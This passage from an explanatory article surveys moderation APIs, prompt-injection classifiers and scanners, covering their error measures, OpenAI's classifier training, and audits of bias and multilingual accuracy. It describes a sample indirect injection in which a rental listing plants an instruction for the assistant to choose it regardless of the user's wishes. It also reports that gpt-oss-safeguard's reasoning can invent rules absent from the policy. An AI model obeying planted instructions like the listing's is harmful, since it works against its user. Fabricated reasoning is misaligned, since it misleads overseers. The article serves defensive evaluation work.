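# Moderation APIs, embedding filters and prompt-injection scanners such as garak: what they detect and where they fall short

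## What the tools are and how their errors are counted

Moderation APIs, embedding filters and prompt classifiers are programs that screen the text going into and out of a large language model. A moderation API is a hosted service that scores text or images against a fixed list of harm categories. An embedding filter converts a prompt into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measures the embedding's distance from those of known attacks or runs a small classifier on it. A prompt classifier is any model trained to detect whether an input is an attack. A scanner, such as the open-source tool garak, instead sends test attacks to a model and reports how often they succeed.

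All of these tools make mistakes. A filter can let an attack through to the model, or it can flag a harmless request, which may turn away someone with a legitimate question. Published figures for the same tool can differ widely, often because the testers tested it for different things or counted different errors.

### One request through an application

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find a flat to rent. The application joins the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Before the model receives this text, an input filter can check the message. A moderation API checks for harmful content, and an embedding filter or prompt classifier checks for attacks. The model then calls a tool, such as a search of rental listings. The application can check the call before it runs and the returned text before the model receives it. Finally, the model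 writes an answer, and an output filter, often the same moderation API, checks it before the user sees it.

Commercial products follow this layout fairly closely. Microsoft offers checks at four points in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview and work only for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a guide to its NeMo Guardrails library, lists another check, on documents that the application retrieves for the model, but describes input and output checks as the most common.

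A check covers only the place where the developer put it. In Foundry, an agent's own set of checks completely replaces the set on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on input and output but none on its tools, so whatever the tools return reaches the model unscanned. The toolkit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has a similar gap. When several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. To check the steps in between, a developer has to attach checks to the tools themselves.

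A developer can save time by running an input check alongside the model, but the model may then start work that the check would have stopped. When an application streams an answer word by word, OpenAI delivers the moderation scores only after the whole answer is generated, and by then the user may have read most of it.

A flagged item does not have to be blocked. Foundry lets developers either annotate a flagged item or annotate and block it, and OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy. A false alarm does much less harm when it is only logged than when it blocks a customer's request.

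A scanner tests a system from the outside and does not block anything. It sends attack prompts as a user would, either to the bare model or to the whole application with its filters on, and a component called a detector classifies each response as a successful or failed attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. When the scanner tests an application with filters on, it measures the filters and model together, so a failed attack does not show which of them stopped it.

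### Harmful content, jailbreaks and injections

Filters look for different things, which people often confuse. A filter may check for harmful content, for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model to break its own safety rules, or for prompt injection, in which a text carries instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, addresses this by using three separate yes-or-no questions, each with its own criteria. It counts an attempt to redirect the task as injection, whether or not the content is harmful.

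Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse. To define injection, they split what a model reads into the system prompt, the user's message and data such as web pages or tool results. The model should follow the system prompt and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. An injection is text that the model obeys over the instructions of the operator or user. It is direct when it is in the user's message and indirect when it is in the data.

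Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but neither category contains the other. Someone who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has injected an instruction but hasn't jailbroken the model, because they have broken only the shop's rules. If a model has no system prompt, coaxing forbidden content out of it is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no operator's instruction to override.

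A prompt injection can contain no harmful content. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to research apartments by certain criteria, and a listing with a planted instruction to pick it regardless of what the user wants. Such an instruction need not be hateful, violent, sexual or illegal, so a content classifier should pass it, but an injection classifier should flag it because the landlord has no authority to instruct the user's assistant. If the user had typed the same preference, neither classifier should flag it.

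So a moderation API that gives the listing a low score is working correctly. OpenAI's moderation categories range from harassment to graphic violence, but none covers jailbreaks or injections. Microsoft sells its attack filters as a separate feature, Prompt Shields, which distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks by a third party who wrote a document the model will read.

An instruction's wording doesn't show whether its source has the authority to give it. The same sentence can be a legitimate request from a user or an attack from a web page, and an injection classifier that receives only the text can't reliably distinguish the two. Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, makes a related point about language models themselves, which have no built-in line between data and instructions.

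Meta's two generations of classifier define attacks differently, which changes what they flag. *Prompt-Guard-86M*, from July 2024, sorted text into benign, injection and jailbreak. The injection label covered any out-of-place instruction to a model, and Meta's example was a polite request to recommend one product over others. Meta advised developers to apply both attack labels to third-party text but only the jailbreak label to users' messages, because instructions are routine in users' messages but seldom belong in web pages. The successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, has no injection label, because Meta found the objective "too broad to be useful". It flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. The planted line in the apartment listing, if politely worded, would probably fall under the old injection label but outside the new definition.

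Some direct evidence suggests that a tool built for one task does poorly at another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran several classifiers on the same set of injections and harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety model, caught 42% of the injections, while two classifiers built to detect injections caught 86% and 94%. The comparison is rough because each classifier ran at its default setting. The classifier that caught 94% also flagged 80% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they discuss security or resemble attacks. A classifier can catch most attacks by flagging nearly everything, so its catch rate alone is weak evidence of how well it works.

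### The error measures

Every item that passes through a filter lands in one of four cells. For a moderation API, read "harmful item" for "attack".

| | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | caught attack (true positive) | false alarm (false positive) |
| **Not flagged** | missed attack (false negative) | correctly passed (true negative) |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Each uses only one column of the table. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. It uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how common attacks are (the base rate) as well as on the filter.

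If a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, it catches 900 attacks. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% still leaves 999 false alarms, slightly more than half of all flags.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
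|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 900 | 900 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate before most flags are right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same two precision figures for a hypothetical defence against deception, and adds a third case in which attacks make up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%. The filter with the 1% false positive rate then reaches 47.6% precision without being improved. The paper also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, when attacks are likely to be a larger share of what the filter sees.

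F1, in the table's last row, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either of them is low. Testers of prompt classifiers report F1 most often, but it depends on the base rate because precision does. In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the first filter above would raise 10 false alarms and score an F1 of 0.94. In the million requests, the same filter scores 0.15. Shire and Kim calculated how the base rate would affect a classifier whose F1 exceeded 0.98 on a test set that was about half attacks. Its precision would be 89% with nine harmless prompts per attack and 7% with 999.

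Most filters produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the filter flags an item. Raising it cuts false alarms and loses attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) traced this for Meta's first Prompt Guard, counting only its injection label:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

AUC, which requires no threshold, is the probability that a tool scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. It does not change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing tools but a poor guide to how a tool will perform in use. On Meta's private jailbreak benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Its successor, with an AUC of 0.998, caught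 97.5% at the same rate. The gap can be this wide because AUC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1%, where a busy service has to operate, makes up a hundredth of that average.

For this reason, many newer tests report recall at a 1% false positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests injection classifiers on the results that agents' tools return, does so because an application that screens every tool result sees far more harmless results than injected ones. The testers set each threshold on the same harmless data they then used for measurement, which they note favours the classifiers. A developer has to set the threshold in advance, using whatever data is available.

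### What each kind of evidence can show

Results for the first Prompt Guard also depended heavily on the test. On injections from the same sources as its training data, Meta measured 99.5% recall at a false positive rate of 0.8%. On indirect injections from other sources, recall was 71.4% at a false positive rate of 1.0%. The 21.2% came from Meta's later jailbreak benchmark and the 12.8% from *PromptShield*, both at a false positive rate of about 1%. *PromptShield* was promoting a rival classifier, but the figures could all be correct, because the tests used different attacks and did not all count the same labels.

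When makers test their own tools, they know what the tools were trained on and can keep the test data separate, which outsiders can rarely do. But they also choose the benchmark and the competitors. Outside auditors choose their own data and can put several services through the same test. With a hosted service, they test whatever version is running that week, and OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint.

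Tests on unfamiliar data measure the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was trained or tuned on and the data it processes in use. They can show that a good score doesn't hold on new data, but they can't give the error rate for an application whose traffic resembles neither the training or tuning data nor the test data.

Experiments on scanners compare the detector's verdicts with those of careful human readers. If the two disagree, the attack success rate is wrong, however many attacks the scanner sent. Even if they agree, the test attacks may not resemble the ones a real attacker would try.

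Of these, only observation in live use includes the real base rate and the real mix of harmless requests. Staff can calculate precision by reading the flagged items, but recall is much harder to measure because missed attacks aren't flagged. In the worked example with the 1% false positive rate, 100 missed attacks are among 989,110 unflagged requests, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 requests, on average, to find each one.

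## Moderation APIs: how they work and what their makers report

Harmful text is rare in live traffic, so filters are hard to train and test. In a sample of prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models, about one in 2,500 involved self-harm and one in 5,900 contained hateful threats. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier despite this scarcity. OpenAI has since changed the service's model, but its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still refers readers to the paper for details of how the company collects and labels its data.

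### How OpenAI trained its classifier

The team first defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided the first three by severity. The mildest grades cover harmless content, such as sex education or a commentator quoting hate speech to criticise it. Defining these grades reduced disagreement among the people labelling the data. The finished model scored eight categories: the five broad ones, plus sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. The definitions can't settle every case, because the same words can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. For example, the scheme counts a death threat as violence, even though it may be acceptable in a novel.

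Annotators then labelled text by these definitions, and OpenAI's auditors checked their work. For each category, the auditors calculated an F1 score from ten items that annotators had marked harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. Simple agreement would have been a poor check, because an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with the auditors nearly every time. To find remaining errors, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They treated items where the model and the label disagreed as suspect. If more than 30% of a sample of suspect items were mislabelled, annotators reviewed all the suspect items again.

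OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next, because nearly all traffic is harmless and labeling random samples would have been wasteful. The selection combined random items, items with high scores for a category, and items with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Markov and colleagues compared this method with purely random selection over three rounds, picking about 2,000 items from 500,000 each time. About 40% of the actively chosen items were harmful, against 3.4% of the random ones. For threatening hate, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, so active learning still produced only about 13 examples per round.

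The team also used synthetic examples. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, wrote the first training texts for categories such as self-harm, for which the team found few public datasets. Other synthetic examples addressed bias. An early version of the classifier had rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, apparently because the most frequently insulted groups appear in so much of the hateful training text. OpenAI wrote templates that insulted either a demographic group or an object such as a blanket, and labelled only the insults to groups as hateful. The model then had to learn that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough on its own to make a text hateful. After the team added 69,000 of these curated examples, the average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

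### What the score measures

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. To calculate it, a tester sorts the test items by the classifier's score, then gradually lowers the threshold and plots precision against recall at each step. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. Suppose two posts out of ten are hateful, and the classifier ranks them first and fourth. Flagging only the top post catches half of the hateful posts with a precision of 100%. Catching both requires flagging four posts, two of them wrongly, which gives a precision of 50%, so the average precision is 0.75.

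A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test set. An AUPRC of 0.417 would therefore be worse than chance if half the items were hateful, and very good if one in a thousand were. Scores are comparable only on the same test data. Within one test set, AUPRC suits rare harms better than AUC does, because a classifier can get a high AUC just by ranking many obviously harmless items at the bottom.

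OpenAI measured the rise from 0.417 to 0.551 on its own live traffic, as an average over three training runs. The same experiment covered other categories and a third set of training data:

| AUPRC on live traffic | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 labelled from live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
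| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped with hate, which they were written for, but the score for graphic violence fell. Real traffic helped far more, and in every category. OpenAI didn't test live data without the synthetic examples, so the table doesn't show how much they contributed once live data was added. The classifier got worse when the team generated twice as many artificial texts as it had labelled ones and let the generating prompt decide their labels.

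The first column shows how badly a classifier can do under distribution shift. Public datasets consist largely of short posts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while the prompts OpenAI receives are usually much longer and often contain worked examples. The team added a component that measured how differently the model represented public and live text, and trained the model to reduce that difference while still classifying correctly. This method requires live text but no labels for it. With public data only, it raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. With labelled live data added, the gain was only 0.011, and the hate score dropped slightly. Developers whose users write very differently from those of OpenAI's other customers should expect some loss of accuracy for the same reason.

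### The current model

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced omni-moderation, which is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. Six of the model's 13 categories apply to images. The AUPRC figures are for text only. OpenAI published them in June 2026 from tests it ran at the 2024 release.

| Category | Applies to images | AUPRC, text |
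|---|---|---|
| Harassment | no | 0.832 |
| Harassment/threatening | no | 0.637 |
| Hate | no | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | no | 0.711 |
| Illicit (advice on wrongdoing) | no | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | no | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | yes | 0.841 |
| Self-harm/intent | yes | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | yes | 0.673 |
| Sexual | yes | 0.950 |
| Sexual/minors | no | 0.872 |
| Violence | yes | 0.875 |
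| Violence/graphic | yes | 0.822 |

Every subcategory scores lower than its parent. Some of the gap may come from the measure, since a subcategory is usually rarer than its parent and AUPRC tends to fall as the share of harmful examples falls. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the model is much worse at detecting threats than ordinary harassment.

The figures are also hard to compare with those for the 2022 model. OpenAI cites the public test set it released with the 2022 paper, but that set had labels for only eight categories, and the sheet doesn't give a source for the other five categories' labels. If the eight shared rows are comparable, the scores for harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832 and for graphic violence from 0.606 to 0.822, while hate barely changed (0.797 to 0.790) and sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.950. The sheet's only evidence on bias is the old rise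 from 0.417 to 0.551, which it attributes to an earlier version of the model. That is weak evidence even for the earlier version, because a classifier can rank hateful text better overall and still flag harmless mentions of some groups too often.

A score of zero can mean that the model didn't assess the input for that category. If a developer sends an image with no text, the model returns 0 for all seven text-only categories, so a racist caricature gets a hate score of 0. Sexual images of children are also outside the model's scope, and OpenAI tells developers not to submit suspected ones. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, approved organisations have had a separate classifier for such images since 16 November 2026 to help them prioritise images for human review. The moderation model doesn't classify audio. The developer of a voice assistant could send it a transcript, but that would omit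 whatever the tone of voice conveyed.

OpenAI's biggest claims for the 2024 upgrade concern languages other than English. Only about 5% of the 2022 model's training samples were non-English, and Markov and colleagues said they had not rigorously tested it on non-English text. On a test of 40 languages, OpenAI reports that omni-moderation improved on its immediate predecessor by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages. Scores in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati improved by 70%. In Spanish, Chinese and seven other languages, the new model scored higher than its predecessor did in English.

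The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). If these multiples refer to AUPRC, as they appear to in OpenAI's chart, the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu, because the new score can't exceed 1. So the multiples are large partly because the old model was so poor. OpenAI used its own test set, which it describes as hard. Outsiders can't check whether the examples resemble what people write in those languages, and a developer can't work out from a gain in AUPRC what share of harmful Telugu text the model now catches.

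### Turning scores into decisions

For each item, OpenAI's moderation API returns one overall flag, plus a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for every category. Developers can use OpenAI's verdicts as they are or set their own thresholds on the scores. The flag follows OpenAI's policy, which may not suit the product. For example, a frame from a war film in OpenAI's documentation gets a violence score above 0.8, but a film-editing service would probably want to allow the image.

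OpenAI says that it calibrated the scores in the 2024 model. In a calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 items with a score of 0.8 really do violate the policy. This lets a developer derive a threshold from costs. If an item has probability *p* of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

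*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The operator of a homework helper for children might consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and flag everything that scores above 0.1. A crime writers' forum with the opposite priorities would flag only text that scores above 0.9.

The calculation depends on the developer's traffic resembling the data OpenAI used for calibration. If harmful items are much rarer in the application, fewer than 80 in 100 items scored 0.8 will be violations. Labelling a sample of the application's own traffic is the safest way to check. Developers may also have to repeat the check. In 2024 OpenAI promised that scores would be much more consistent across future models, but it warns in its current guide that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

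Since 4 June 2026, developers have been able to ask for moderation scores in the same request that generates a response. The API returns separate results for the input and the output. The model generates a response whatever the input scores are, so the application has to check the results before showing or acting on the response. OpenAI lists several pitfalls. A moderation step can fail and return an error instead of scores, and code that doesn't check for errors might treat this as a pass. A refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with. When the model uses a tool, moderation covers the arguments it sends and the output it receives, but not the tool's name or description.

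### Injection screening as a separate product

A prompt injection can contain nothing harmful, like the planted line in the apartment listing, and none of the moderation API's 13 categories covers injections. A developer therefore can't tell from a pass whether a text contains one. The large cloud providers sell separate screening for injections.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields scans third-party documents for planted commands that would, for example, falsify information, steal or delete data, defraud the user or spread malware. Each check returns one yes-or-no result for whether it found an attack and another for whether it blocked the text. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters for a prompt and the same limit for up to five documents combined, so an application has to split a long report into pieces before screening it. Microsoft also offers an add-on called spotlighting,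 now in preview, which re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. Spotlighting doesn't detect attacks itself, and it increases the number of tokens the model has to process.

The content filters in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service, unlike OpenAI's, cover prompt injection as well as harmful content. Their categories are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "Prompt Attack", which AWS says covers both injections and jailbreaks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a developer sets the filter's strength to none, low, medium or high and chooses whether it blocks an attack or only reports it.

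Developers using Google's Model Armor set one level for injection and jailbreak detection and separate levels for sexually explicit, dangerous, harassing and hateful content. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes these as confidence levels. The "high" setting flags a text only when the service detects a violation with high confidence, and "low and above" flags it at any level of confidence.

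### Other providers' harm categories

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's counterpart to OpenAI's moderation API, covers four categories of harm in text and images: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It grades each item as safe, low, medium or high. The grades measure severity, unlike Google's levels. Severity is separate from likelihood, since one text may be almost certainly a mild insult and another only possibly a serious threat. By default, Microsoft filters text graded medium or above for models that it hosts, so text graded low, such as prejudiced opinions and mild violence in fiction, gets through.

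The providers also define their categories differently. Microsoft includes harassment and bullying under hate, while OpenAI has separate harassment categories. Advice on shoplifting fits OpenAI's "illicit" category and probably Amazon's "misconduct", but none of Microsoft's four harm categories clearly covers it. A developer who switches services can therefore lose coverage of some content even if the new service is just as accurate. Microsoft does let developers define their own categories, though some of these are still in preview. It trained and tested its text models for the four harms on eight languages, and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

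Different definitions also complicate comparisons between services. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2022 model with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Each did better on data labelled according to its maker's definitions. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's model scored 0.797 for hate and Perspective scored 0.691. On comments released by Jigsaw, Perspective scored 0.977 for toxicity and OpenAI's model scored 0.930, although OpenAI had no toxicity category and had to approximate one. OpenAI's model also led on two outside sets of hateful posts that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, but by smaller margins (0.647 to 0.596 and 0.905 to 0.875).

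Nobody will be able to rerun that comparison once Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that this will happen after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Developers who don't want to depend on a hosted service can download and run an open model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which won't change until they replace it. The open models also vary in scope. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard lists 23 categories, including malware, copyright and unauthorised professional advice as well as violence and hate, but prompt injection is missing from that list too.

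### Policies that the developer writes

In most of these services the provider decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that instead take the developer's own policy as input along with each item, and explains how they differ from the moderation API. A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and has to infer the labellers' rule from them, so changing the rule means gathering new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the text of the policy. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a shop could write one about fake reviews, neither of which fits any of OpenAI's 13 categories.

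The model returns a verdict and its reasoning, which the developer can read to see why a borderline item failed. But the reasoning is not a reliable record. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), it can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy.

OpenAI's main test gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a similar internal OpenAI tool. This scoring makes the models look less accurate on individual policies than they are. For example, a model that judged each of six policies correctly 88% of the time, independently, would get all six right 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say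 how many policies it used. On the public test set from 2022, both models had an F1 of 82.9%, about three points above GPT-5. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, they scored one to two points below GPT-5.

OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still beat these models. It gives no figures for that comparison, and its tables don't include omni-moderation, so developers can't tell from them how much accuracy they would give up for the flexibility.

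A conventional classifier reads the text and produces its scores directly. A reasoning model is slower because it also has to read the policy and write out its reasoning, word by word, before it reaches a verdict. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and needs its own high-end graphics processor. In *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI recommends the smaller one to developers who need faster answers. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all the computing power.

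In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers like those in the moderation API to pick out the relevant content, and the slower Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI tunes these classifiers for high recall because Safety Reasoner doesn't review what they miss. Sometimes the review runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, but OpenAI may then have to step in after the fact.

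Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, timed each model on the same 450 prompts. The testers ran the open models on their own powerful processors and timed them on the same machine. They could reach omni-moderation only through OpenAI's hosted service, so its times also include network delay. A developer with slower hardware would get different results.

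A written policy can also cover what the fixed categories leave out. IBM's Granite Guardian takes its criteria from the developer, and Artificial Analysis wrote a rule for it that listed jailbreak attempts alongside violence and fraud. A developer could add injections in the same way, but OpenAI's accuracy tests don't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard would apply such a rule. That system is itself a language model reading text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI tested both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard as chatbots, a use it advises against, and they resisted injected instructions less well than the general models they were built from.

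## Moderation services under outside audit

Outsiders can test a commercial moderation service by sending it labelled text and counting its mistakes, though they can't inspect the service itself. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. OpenAI released omni-moderation in September 2024, so the OpenAI results describe an older model.

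### Hate speech aimed at particular groups

The auditors used four English datasets. Civil Comments (50,000 texts in the test) and HateXplain (14,000) contain mainly explicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC (33,000), and ToxiGen (7,800) focus on implicit hate, which belittles a group through stereotypes or insinuation, often without a slur. Each service returns scores for several categories, so the auditors picked the categories that best fitted each dataset's definition of hate and used the highest score among them.

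Each cell below gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, then the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments (explicit, longer) | HateXplain (explicit, short) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% |
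| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% |

No service did well on all three. Google's service missed very little explicit hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless texts. OpenAI's service missed 9% of the hateful posts in HateXplain and 53% of those in SBIC. The table omits ToxiGen because the published figures for OpenAI's service on that dataset are inconsistent. The two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70%.

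Error rates varied across the eight groups in the study. The services often missed hate aimed at disabled people and implicit hate aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. Microsoft's service was particularly likely to miss hate aimed at Asian and Latino people. The services also often flagged harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong.

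These comparisons could mislead if the texts about one group were harder to classify. The auditors therefore took about 35,000 sentences that mentioned a marginalised group, swapped in the matching word for the dominant group and compared the scores. Words for gay people raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people often lowered the score. The auditors suspect the training data contained too few examples of hate against this group. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

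To find out what triggered the mistakes, the auditors hid words in different combinations and measured how much each word contributed to the score. Two of them then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral or descriptive mentions of a group made up from 22% (Perspective) to 53% (Google) of a service's false alarms, and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech) made up 6% to 9%. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms, 6% of Amazon's and none of Google's or Perspective's. For every service, the most common identified cause of misses was implicit hate or a descriptive statement with no obvious trigger word.

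These percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they don't measure what fraction of counter-speech or reclaimed slurs a service flags. If a dataset contains few reclaimed slurs, a service could flag every one and they would still be a small part of its false alarms. The same applies to dialects such as African-American English, which accounted for 1% to 7% of the mistakes.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how moderation tools handle reclaimed slurs. They ran 300 social media posts through omni-moderation, Perspective API and three open models (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the community concerned had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. The slur was reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

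The study measured agreement between the tools and the community's majority verdict with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across these tools and four general-purpose models, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Omni-moderation gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory posts containing a slur against women scored close to zero for hate. The study also reports written explanations from omni-moderation, but the API returns only scores, so the study's other results for that service warrant some caution.

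Part of the disagreement is probably unavoidable, because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, and a moderation service that receives only the post lacks that information. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that services might do better if they also received details about the sender, the receiver and the forum's topic.

ShieldGemma, like gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a written policy as input along with the text. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, and Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general drop, not to the model distinguishing the two better. A platform that made the same change would also miss more real abuse.

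### Other languages

Hartmann and colleagues tested only English. The outside tests in other languages mostly use open models, so they can't confirm or refute OpenAI's own multilingual results for omni-moderation.

Models can do well in widely used European languages even without special training. GuardBench, an independent benchmark, has more than 30,000 prompts each in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that four of the company's Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% across GuardBench's 40 datasets, although IBM had trained them only on English data. IBM attributes this to the multilingual language model it built them on.

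That advantage shrinks for languages with less training text. In the tests on African languages in *UbuntuGuard* (2026), every model family did best on the English version. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 97% in English, but *UbuntuGuard* calls such figures a "deceptive ceiling" for low-resource languages.

*SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing model, tested open models on two multilingual sets of prompts. WildGuard's F1 was 0.77 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.55 on RTP-LX, a collection of real toxic prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.84 and 0.52 on the same sets. Several models kept high precision but missed much of the harmful text outside English. The two sets differ in content as well as language, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone. The testers also ran Qwen3Guard in its loose mode, which lets through text it rates controversial.

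A long list of supported languages is weak evidence of good coverage. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's developers report 119, but that the multilingual training data was largely machine-translated from English. Translated data is unlikely to include an insult that exists only in Yoruba.

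Targeted training may close much of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a model trained on English and ten Indian languages. In the paper's own evaluation, the model's F1 on users' prompts was 0.891 in English and only 0.012 lower on average in the other ten.

### The BELLS comparison

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a prompt is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six models used this way with five specialised tools. The tests, run in January and February 2025, used BELLS, a benchmark that comes mainly from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

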